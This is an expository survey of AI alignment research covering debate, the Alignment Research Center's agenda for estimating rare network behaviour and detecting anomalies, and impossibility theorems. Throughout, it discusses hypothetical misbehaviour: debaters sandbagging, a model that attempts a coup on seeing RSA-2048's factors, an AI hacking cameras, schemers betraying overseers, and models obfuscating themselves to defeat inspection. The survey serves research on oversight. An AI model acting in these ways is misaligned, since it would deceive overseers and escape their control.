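Researchers who think these problems can be solved can point to progress. Training with a critic reduced one kind of cheating. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism recovered most of the lost accuracy, so longer debates might make up for a wider gap between judge and debaters. Several judges voting together also did better than one. Nobody has given a general reason why exploration guarantees or better human judgements should be impossible.

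The opposing view is that each of these repairs will stop working as the debaters improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success in all four declined as the overseen system became stronger. Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice. The simplest way to ensure this is to use two copies of one model, but that gives both of them the same reason to hold something back.

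For now, people on both sides recommend much the same use of debate. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to a slightly superhuman AI in a low-stakes setting, and hope to extend it later. One idea for extending it is to debate many candidate actions before the AI takes any of them, instead of correcting the AI afterwards. Someone who thinks debate has a permanent limit could support the current safety case and object only to the extension.

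Experiments with increasingly capable models could test which view is right. One team could secretly train some models to hold back in debates, and another could try to identify those models without seeing examples of the missing arguments. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, exploration hacking would look like a solvable subproblem. If it succeeded only with models weaker than its best trusted model, debate would probably work only for models of intermediate capability.

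A similar test could measure the limits of human judgement. Debaters would train for a long time to persuade human judges on questions whose answers the experimenters knew, without tight word limits. If the hopeful view is right, extra rounds, better protocols or larger panels would keep the judges accurate as the debaters got stronger. If accuracy fell no matter what the experimenters added, that would be strong evidence against debate as a scalable method, though it would not prove the flaw fatal.

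## ARC's agenda: can the behaviour of a neural network be explained?

Debate can show whether an AI's arguments survive criticism, but it gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it meets some rare trigger. ARC hopes to catch such a model by calculating what it would do from its internal workings. Michael Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, lays out the plan in ARC's *Mike's-Eye View*:

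1. Record the network's structure as training creates it.
2. Turn the record into a heuristic explanation that an estimating algorithm can read.
3. Combine the explanation with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

Nobody has to understand the explanation. It may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, provided an algorithm can use it.

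In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman imagines a network that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one in a million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Someone who knew the network's structure could measure each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Neyman expects real networks to have far more complicated structure.

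ARC also hopes to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag any good result that the usual explanation doesn't apply to, such as a reassuring picture from the vault's hacked cameras.

The plan also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour that developers want, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. One reader objected that no fact inside a network determines what its users meant by a request, so even a complete explanation of the network would not show whether it was aligned. ARC can postpone this question while it learns to explain networks, but it must decide what to estimate before it can train a network against the estimate.

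### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says the plan depends mainly on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that people can feasibly find them for neural networks.

He thinks that explanations for neural networks' behaviour very likely exist. If simulated billiard balls spend more time on one side of the table than he expected, he assumes that someone could find out why. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain such things eventually. Neural networks are the exception so far. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. ARC hypothesises that such a model is much more complicated than the systems people have already explained, but not different in kind.

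The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the underlying idea the no-coincidence principle. In ARC's version, every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that is not much longer than the statement of the fact. The explanation need not be a proof. For example, mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If whether a number is prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 430 would start such a pair. The pairs get rarer among larger numbers, but so slowly that they should never run out. Nobody has turned this argument into a proof, but it is a short and convincing reason to expect the result.

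David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts the agenda, offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to ARC's principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture says one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC looked for a simple reason and could not find one. According to Matolcsi, this more or less commits ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed. He finds this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. The example doesn't refute the principle, since someone may still find a simple reason, but ARC's later replies to Matolcsi don't address the example.

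Christiano puts the chance that finding explanations is feasible below 50%. He hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations too.

This is less obvious than it sounds, because an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into about 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in it might require specifying a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests a solution. A small moving pattern called a glider affects the statistics of a large grid only because gliders often form there by chance. Someone who searched random grids with as much computing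 power as the simulation uses would therefore find gliders too. ARC had no general argument that such a search always works, and no clear counterexample.

The same post considers whether ARC has merely moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations", much as Soares says other plans move it elsewhere. ARC answered that reducing alignment to a well-posed search would be progress even if the search proved intractable. But the search needs a general definition of an explanation, and ARC has since made its work on that definition a lower priority.

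### Estimating an average without sampling

Winer uses prime factors to illustrate the kind of estimate ARC wants. Each whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Twelve is 2 × 2 × 3, so its value is −1. The problem is to estimate the average value of all the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Suppose you check 1,000 of them at random and their values add up to 40. There are two ways to use this result:

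- Sampling divides 40 by the 1,000 numbers you checked and estimates the average as 0.04. It assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these.
- Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value tells you nothing about another's. The numbers you didn't check therefore contribute zero. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 4 in 100 million.

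If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically wrong by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate of zero would then be about a thousand times more accurate. 1,000 coin flips often give a total of 40 or more in size, so the sampled total is unremarkable.

But the assumptions could be wrong. If 52 per cent of all the numbers had an even number of prime factors, 0.04 would be correct and the mechanistic estimate would miss the pattern. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 are about equally common in the long run, but not that the values are independent. ARC responds that any such pattern would have a reason, and that someone could give the reason to the estimator as advice.

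The matching sampling principle turns this hope into a conjecture about neural networks. Take any type of network, with any parameters. The principle says that there is an estimator, and an explanation at most a constant number of times longer than the list of parameters, for which three things are true:

- The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
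- Its squared error is no more than ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error of sampling with that many inputs.
- It is mechanistic, like Winer's estimator.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the estimate must typically be within 0.005 of the true average.

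Neyman points out that an obvious way to cheat is to put the answer in the explanation. He therefore requires one explanation to work for so many randomly chosen questions about the same network that it could not list all the answers. A remaining weakness is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers have strong opinions about which algorithms qualify, but an outsider could not settle a disputed case from ARC's wording.

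A simple example shows why such an estimator might match sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so 49 per cent of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. ARC expects only to match sampling in the hardest cases, because some of a network's behaviour really is random, but it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

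For the principle to be useful, developers also have to be able to find the explanation. Under a stronger version of the principle, an algorithm that observes the training can build the explanation in about as much time as the training takes. Building it could then double the cost of training. Neyman calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but a company might disagree if its competitors didn't spend the extra money.

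### Facts that nothing inside the network explains

Matolcsi wrote three posts about the agenda in 2025, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended them to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His biggest worry was what he called empirical regularities. For example, if you give GPT-2 the word "Barack", it will probably continue with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is inside the network. An explanation based on the network alone has to take it as a given that one word often follows the other in the training data.

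An explanation has to assume some facts like this without explaining them. But if it can assume any pattern in the data, it can also assume that "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", and then it can't show whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which patterns an explanation should be allowed to assume. He had noticed that ARC often postponed difficult questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, and he came to think that this was where the project would probably fail.

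At the time, ARC planned to avoid drawing a line by giving the search for explanations a limited computing budget and using a scoring rule to direct it towards whatever mattered most. Matolcsi thought this would be just as hard as drawing the line. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. If the rule rewarded deeper explanations, the search could end up rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, and the budget might run out before it reached anything to do with deception. Rewarding only what the model itself understands would require a definition of what a model understands, and he doubted that such a definition makes sense.

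One reader thought gradient descent already shows that such a rule can exist. As a network reduces its errors, it memorises "Obama" but learns a general rule about falling fruit, without anyone telling it which to do. A good scoring rule for explanations might make the same choices. The reply was that a network only has to make useful predictions, while ARC's search must also expose scheming, even when that doesn't simplify the explanation and has nothing to do with the model's performance.

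An ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi in 2025 that the agenda had a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the full plan failed. Matolcsi answered that empirical regularities would be a problem for this goal too. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that ARC could not avoid the problem in any realistic application to alignment, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still thought the problem was no harder than explaining networks, and would be easier to tackle once networks could be explained.

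Someone else suggested replacing real data with a generative model's output, so that every question about the network would be purely mathematical. But the generative model would also have to learn from real data, so ARC would face the same problem when it tried to explain that model.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 a commenter who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, wrote that the plan had become much more concrete. ARC had previously expected to treat some logical facts as unexplained, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. That was worrying because ARC might then have to treat "the model tells the truth" as unexplained too. It now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a game between two chess programs, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source.

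The commenter also said that ARC no longer needs to decide how to divide its effort among possible explanations. ARC now imagines a single explanation, about as large as the network, that records the structure the network learned. The estimator handles the endless unstructured detail by computing for longer. Under this plan, nobody has to work out that gravity connects the apple and the Moon, because the model never learned that connection.

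This would answer Matolcsi's objection about dividing effort, but ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm that finds such an explanation. A similar question arises when ARC decides which facts about the data to record. The commenter proposes preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a system that prefers simple facts would not accept it as a brute fact about the world. I find this plausible, but ARC has not tested it and does not expect to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

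Winer adds that learning about the world from samples may be safe even though learning about the model that way is not. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Apart from deliberate data poisoning, nothing has optimised the world in that way. Developers could therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, then calculate mechanistically what the model will do with those requests. In simple cases this should even work better than sampling the model's outputs. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, estimating the centre and calculating the model's average output is more accurate than running the model on every sample. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

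The commenter accepted that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious, and said these changes moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. The person who replied, apparently Matolcsi, thanked the commenter for the update and mentioned no longer being close enough to the work to engage with it.

Some of his other objections concern the world outside the network. An AI that runs code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and one that searches the internet depends on what is there. The 2026 reply is that ARC will learn facts about these tools from data too, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers. This works better for a calculator than for people or other AIs, whose behaviour we often explain by their goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, and he doesn't need to know how they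 do it. But the same kind of explanation, "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond", accounts for a reassuring picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

The commenter agreed that this is dangerous when an AI builds another AI or hires people to do a task. ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will manage to align the systems it builds, and would help that AI as it helps human researchers. The agenda therefore excludes part of Matolcsi's objection without solving it.

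Matolcsi also raised a practical problem. ARC wants to watch training from the beginning, partly because cryptography suggests that the structure of a finished network could be hidden. If a company is still building on a base model it trained years ago, ARC will have missed the early training it needed to see. Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan unless the company trained a new model from scratch.

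### Triggers too rare to matter in training

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers could at least include that date in the inputs they consider. Matolcsi's post of the same name discusses an older example of Christiano's in which developers can't include the trigger. The AI behaves well until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. It can easily check the factors by multiplying them, and when it sees the correct ones, it attempts a coup.

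A developer who can't factor the number can't write that input. A random guess at one of the factors would have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be almost zero. Training to reduce it would have practically no effect, because the signal would be tiny compared with the other influences on the network. ARC acknowledged the problem and thought that solving it would need a more sophisticated method, but Matolcsi knew of no specific proposal.

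More ordinary triggers also cause trouble. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three will occur together about eight times in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation, which comes from the world rather than the model, would make the real figure much higher.

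ARC held that an estimate only has to reflect what the model knows. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable for catching a scheming model, which must have some idea of when it will have an opportunity to act. But he thought it would not help a developer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave by accident, because the model probably doesn't know that either. He also said that if the aim is to extract a schemer's private estimate of when to act, ARC has returned to the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

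*Returning to ARC* suggests a different way to use an estimator. Christiano imagines using it during a particular incident to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. In the RSA-2048 example, this might avoid the problem of tiny probabilities, since the trigger would already have appeared. But it would not remove the plan from the model beforehand, and it would fail if the AI could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. For that case, Christiano says, ARC would need to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only the observations.

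### Good results for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a good result has an unusual cause. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) criticises it for raising too many false alarms. Suppose an AI has guarded the diamond through thousands of ordinary burglaries. A robber then sends in a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training. Matolcsi doubts that any rule could flag camera tampering as unusual without also flagging the nanobot defence. His colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like the nanobots, while he thought a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. Nobody could test which view was right, because no algorithm existed.

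ARC had a clever idea for telling tampering apart from honest novelty. If an AI fools two cameras and you remove the action that fools one of them, the cameras will contradict each other. If you remove half of an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but both cameras will agree that it is gone. Matolcsi liked the idea but found several weaknesses in it:

- An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and a half-finished version of that plan might not produce contradictory pictures.
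- If the robber also attacks the cameras, half of an honest defence would leave some of them showing the truth and others a fake, so the test would accuse an innocent AI.
- He could not see why anybody would need heuristic explanations to run the test.

ARC also studied an easier case, in which the right answer is whatever a slow but trustworthy AI would give, and the detector only has to flag when a faster AI's answer would differ. Matolcsi thought this might be no easier in practice. For example, the slow system could be an exhaustive search through every possible game of chess, and the fast one a neural network with good judgement. They would often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how to match the network's activity to the steps of the search.

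His most serious objection is about deceptive alignment. A schemer that behaves well in training and later betrays people may do both for the same reason, to gain power. A detector that looks for a change of motive would then miss the betrayal. With a stricter definition of "the usual reason", the detector might catch it, but would probably raise more false alarms.

These objections remain unanswered. Winer admits he can't explain how the tool would work, and ARC has mostly set that question aside while it tries to understand why models perform well at all.

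### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC has postponed the problems of real data and unusual mechanisms, so the best evidence about its agenda is how well it can explain networks in purely mathematical settings.

The earliest test, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), compared ways to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs. A simple method loosely based on ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which chooses inputs likely to cause the output and then corrects for that choice. Matolcsi called this a negative result for the agenda, though he did not consider such early experiments conclusive.

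In 2025 ARC found mechanistic methods that could compete with sampling on several problems involving random mathematical objects. These included estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a list of random geometric conditions, and estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The strongest result, from May 2026, is an algorithm that estimates a particular network's average output from its parameters, without running it on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) describes the algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each neuron receives signals from the whole previous layer.

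The algorithm uses cumulants, which are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The simplest are the mean, the variance and the covariance between two neurons, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates those of each layer in turn. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output can be calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without trying any inputs. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a more accurate answer.

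For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of about ten million. In some cases its squared error was less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, sampling takes longer than the algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width. Ignoring constant factors, a network 256 neurons wide would need about 65,000 samples to reach the accuracy that the algorithm reaches in the time it takes to draw 256.

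The advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer, which matters to ARC because the catastrophes it wants to prevent would be rare events. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another, a small demonstration that developers can use them as a training objective. ARC has since launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve these algorithms.

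But the networks had random parameters and normally distributed inputs. The proofs cover only certain activation functions, although the experiments used more realistic ones. The method also performs worse on deeper networks.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the simplest cumulants are usually the largest, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. Even in a two-layer network, this may no longer be true after the second layer is trained. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported partial progress on a different method for that case. The method assumes a very wide hidden layer.

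The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how far ARC still is from its goal. One ten-parameter network picks out the second-largest number in a list of two. ARC worked out by hand that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to its measured error rate. This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

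They also measured how complete their explanation was by adding up how surprising its steps were, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single coin flip. Checking the signs and sizes of parameters added 14 bits, and comparing the strengths of the network's responses in different regions added another 26. The total of 40 was plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training had applied to the network, so they considered the network fully understood.

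The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that does the same task with three numbers. They do not understand one with 432 parameters that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They found that some of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number with one position left out. With this knowledge they could design a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but they could not predict the original's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

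In August 2026 Christiano said that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A reader replied that their own tool could already calculate the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly, but the code was private, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Matolcsi has said what would change his mind. If ARC explained networks that do only one task, such as finding the second-largest number, he would be impressed but would want to see how specialised the method was. If a single method explained several networks trained on different tasks, he would be extremely surprised and would start to hope that it could work on real data too.

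## Impossibility theorems and general obstructions

An impossibility theorem can show that a flaw is fatal, but only for proposals that meet its premises. Developers can avoid the premises of several theorems cited against AI alignment.

### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a launch code. Rice's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s, establishes this for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

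To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a launch code. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and sends the code if P finishes. The checker's answer for the new program would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work this out for every program, so the checker can't exist.

When Yudkowsky invited readers of his 2022 list to name difficulties he had left out, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied with five. One was that interpretability tools can't, in general, select models that have a particular behaviour, which he thought was clear from Rice's theorem. He added that developers might still be able to check that a model's mechanism has some property that guarantees the behaviour. For example, if a program has no instruction that could open a network connection,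 searching its text can confirm that it won't send data over a network.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but suggest that developers could build AIs only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from an AI's architecture, not from a check on a finished model.

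Building an AI from proven parts works only for properties that survive when the parts are combined. If every step in a sequence finishes, so does the whole sequence. But a program that reads private files and another that posts text online may each be harmless alone and leak secrets together. Today's developers also train a network and accept whatever parameters come out, rather than assembling it from proven parts.

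A post on the forum LessWrong, *design implement and verify*, objects that the argument from Rice's theorem proves too much, because it applies equally to the property of adding two numbers correctly. A program might add correctly until it finds a counterexample to some unsolved conjecture, then start returning zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it always adds correctly, but programmers still write addition programs that they know will work by choosing simple ones.

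*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies similarly to an argument that computability theory rules out containing a superintelligence. CSER argues that a disciplined person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle, because they do things for reasons. It expects a superintelligence to mostly run routines that finish and help it solve its problems.

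This reply is weaker than the one about addition. Programmers choose addition programs partly because they are easy to understand, whereas training selects a network because it performs well, so a network can be very hard to check even if it is far from arbitrary.

One commenter in another discussion accepted that nobody needs a method that works on all programs, but thought the real difficulty was justifying a claim about one program in an open-ended environment. An AI might face any situation, including a request to run somebody else's program. A guarantee that covers every situation can therefore require a method that works on all programs.

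Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network that reads a limited amount of text, since somebody could in principle try every input. But a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so trying them all would take too much computation.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines these limits in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He claims to prove that no algorithm for certifying the safety of a highly expressive AGI can avoid all mistakes, approve every safe system and finish in a reasonable time, all at once. The argument uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem when the range of inputs is unlimited, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem when the certifier has to cover finite machines of every size. Under Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide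 whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is true in all finite structures.

A developer doesn't need all three properties. Completeness is the easiest to give up, because a certifier can reject thousands of safe AIs as long as it approves one that is good enough to use. The result therefore rules out a universal certifier, but not a plan that certifies only AIs designed to be certified. It leaves open whether such AIs could compete with ordinary ones.

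Yudkowsky's own pessimism doesn't depend on theorems of this kind, since he doesn't claim that any problem on MIRI's list is impossible in principle.

### A network that nobody can inspect

Another of Hubinger's five difficulties is that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training, even with arbitrarily good tools for looking inside it. He wrote that a deceptive model might influence its own training in a way that hides the deception cryptographically.

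One participant in the discussion at first doubted that a model could use encryption to hide from an inspector who can see the whole program and its working memory. The inspector should be able to find the key, or at least reject any model that uses encryption. The same participant then countered that if a perfect detector of encryption existed, an AI could run it on itself and use encryption only if the result was negative, which would make the result wrong. But the AI can't do this if the detector needs more computation than the AI has, and a detector that is allowed to return "not sure" avoids the contradiction.

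Indistinguishability obfuscation, the kind of scrambling that worries ARC, is a more serious threat. The standard definition requires that if two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, no feasible computation can tell which of them was scrambled. Cryptographers had hoped for a stronger guarantee, that a scrambled program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, but Barak and others proved in 2001 that this is impossible for some programs.

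The weaker kind is still enough to defeat inspection. Christiano's model attempts a coup when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Suppose A is a harmless model, and B(t) is the same model except that it attempts a coup if somebody shows it a prime factor of RSA-2048 smaller than t. We pad A to the same size as B(t) and scramble both.

1. If t is smaller than both factors, nothing can trigger the coup, so B(t) always behaves exactly like A. No feasible inspector can tell the scrambled copies apart. If the inspector approves A, it has to approve B(t) as well.
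2. If t is larger than the smaller factor, the trigger works. Suppose the inspector correctly rejects B(t).
3. The verdict then changes as t passes the smaller factor. By halving the range again and again, somebody could find that factor after about 1,000 inspections.

The inspector could therefore be used to factor RSA-2048. If that is infeasible, no realistic inspector can reliably approve the harmless model and reject the dangerous one. Without the scrambling, an inspector could notice a suspicious test for factors and reject the model as a precaution. Boyle, Chung and Pass proved a more general version of this argument in 2014.

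The argument shows that an uninspectable model could exist, but not that training would produce one. Known methods of obfuscation make programs enormously slower, so there is no obvious reason why training that rewards performance would produce an obfuscated model. A model would probably have to obfuscate itself deliberately while gradient descent was still changing its parameters. Inspectors could also refuse to approve any network they don't understand, but at present they would have to reject every large one.

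### Watching the structure form

ARC wants a worst-case solution, so it can't rely on obfuscation being unlikely. It plans to record structure during training, which is meant to give its estimator everything the model learns. If the model later made a plan based on chemistry that no person knows, the estimator would have that chemistry too and could account for it. The same should be true of rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position.

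Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest. He expects developers to use the second model to align the ordinary network, then deploy the ordinary network for economic reasons.

Watching a network's training would plausibly help. A scrambled network may have a simple description, namely the original program and the steps that scrambled it. Nobody can recover this description from the finished network, but someone who watched the scrambling would already have it. Winer suspects that a record of training is closely related to a short recipe for producing the network, though ARC doesn't fully understand the connection. ARC believes that an estimate can't withstand an adversary without this record, and Winer thinks training probably reveals all the relevant facts, but neither claim has been proved.

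Recording all of a model's training takes proportionally much more computing power when a developer is only retraining an existing model. Suppose the original training used 100 units of computing power and the retraining uses one. If recording doubles the computing power needed, the developer can record the retraining with one extra unit. But, as Matolcsi pointed out, that record will miss whatever the model learned earlier, including any tendency to scheme.

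To get a full record, the developer would have to repeat the original training with recording switched on. This would bring the total to 202 units instead of one, leaving the method far from competitive for that model. Saved copies from earlier in training would show roughly when each ability appeared, but might miss the steps in between. A developer who builds on another developer's published model may not have the data needed to repeat its training.

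A company that trains a new model from scratch avoids this problem, and every later version can build on its record. But the cryptographic argument would still apply to existing models.

### What behaviour can reveal about values

An AI might also learn what people want by watching what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to the person, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour, including mistakes. The AI sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out R.

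Suppose a woman loses a game of chess. She might have wanted to win but played badly, or wanted to lose and chosen her moves well. She might also have wanted nothing and moved the pieces by habit. Her moves fit all three explanations, and watching more games won't help us choose between them if each one accounts for everything she would ever do.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this isn't enough. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone who has the true planner and reward can compute the behaviour by running one on the other, so

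K(behaviour) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

The explanation "she wants nothing and always behaves like this" needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. It is therefore never much more complex than the true explanation, and may be simpler, because it doesn't have to identify which of her actions were mistakes. Reversing the sign of the reward in the true explanation and making the planner seek the worst outcome also adds very little complexity. An AI guided only by simplicity could conclude that people want the opposite of what they do want.

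The proof assumes that the AI starts with no information about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to supply some "normative assumptions" that observation can't provide. One such assumption might be that people who regret an action probably made a mistake. People understand one another fairly well, perhaps because they share many such assumptions. An AI could study people's brains, but someone would still have to tell it which processes count as wanting something.

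The theorem is fatal to a plan that relies only on behaviour and simplicity. If researchers are willing to add assumptions, the remaining subproblem is to find good ones. The theorem is a weaker objection to a plan that aims only for corrigibility.

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a conversation in which people and AIs have to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives, with high probability. Nayebi proved a lower bound on how much they have to communicate, which holds even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. When there are enough agents or objectives, they have to communicate a lot, however intelligent they are. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, so people have to agree on fewer objectives or decide which matter most.

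This result is more informative for developers than Rice's theorem because it shows what makes the task resource-intensive. The paper also gives algorithms that reach agreement, so alignment is possible in this model. A plan that merely requires an AI not to seize power has far fewer objectives to communicate, so the bound is only a weak objection to it.

Nayebi's result for agents with limited computing power is harder to avoid. If there are very many possible situations and developers can sample only some of them, they will miss rare situations with disastrous outcomes, which leaves room for reward hacking. He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. ARC hopes instead to drop the premise that developers must rely on sampling, by calculating the risk.

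### What mathematicians mean by an obstruction

An obstruction is a reason why every approach in a class must fail, whatever its details. The problem may still be solvable, but only by an approach outside that class.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained the idea in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, using his work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. When Tao did this work, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. He altered the equations but kept the law governing their energy and many of the other features that people had tried to use in proofs. He then proved that a flow could "blow up" under the altered equations.

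So nobody can prove that real fluids stay smooth using only the features that the two sets of equations share, because the same proof would apply to the altered equations, where the conclusion is false. Tao said that counterexamples to nearby problems save mathematicians a great deal of time by keeping them from pursuing methods that can't work.

One alignment researcher cited this interview and said the field was "in shambles" partly because it had not absorbed the idea. In this researcher's view, many people work on approaches that others already more or less know can't reach the hard problems. The related complaint under Greenblatt's post was that alignment has no body of clear, major obstructions that are well understood and widely agreed upon.

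Alignment has some clear general obstructions, which rule out whole classes of methods. They include the argument from scrambled networks, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the human simulator in the ELK report, and Li and colleagues' lower bound on checking fragile arguments.

Hubinger describes another possible obstruction in his reply to Yudkowsky's list. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. This can't guarantee that no deception remains, because a model could misbehave only under a condition that is much easier to recognise than to produce, such as being shown the factors of RSA-2048.

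Researchers have used some of these results much as Tao describes. ARC turned to watching training because of the argument from cryptography. But most practical safety work doesn't claim to handle the worst case, so researchers can accept all these results and continue that work. One commenter discussed a planned proof that AGI can't be contained. They expected it to resemble Rice's theorem and to be only slightly relevant because its premises would be too strong. The complaint is therefore fair if it means that no accepted obstruction rules out the main practical approaches.

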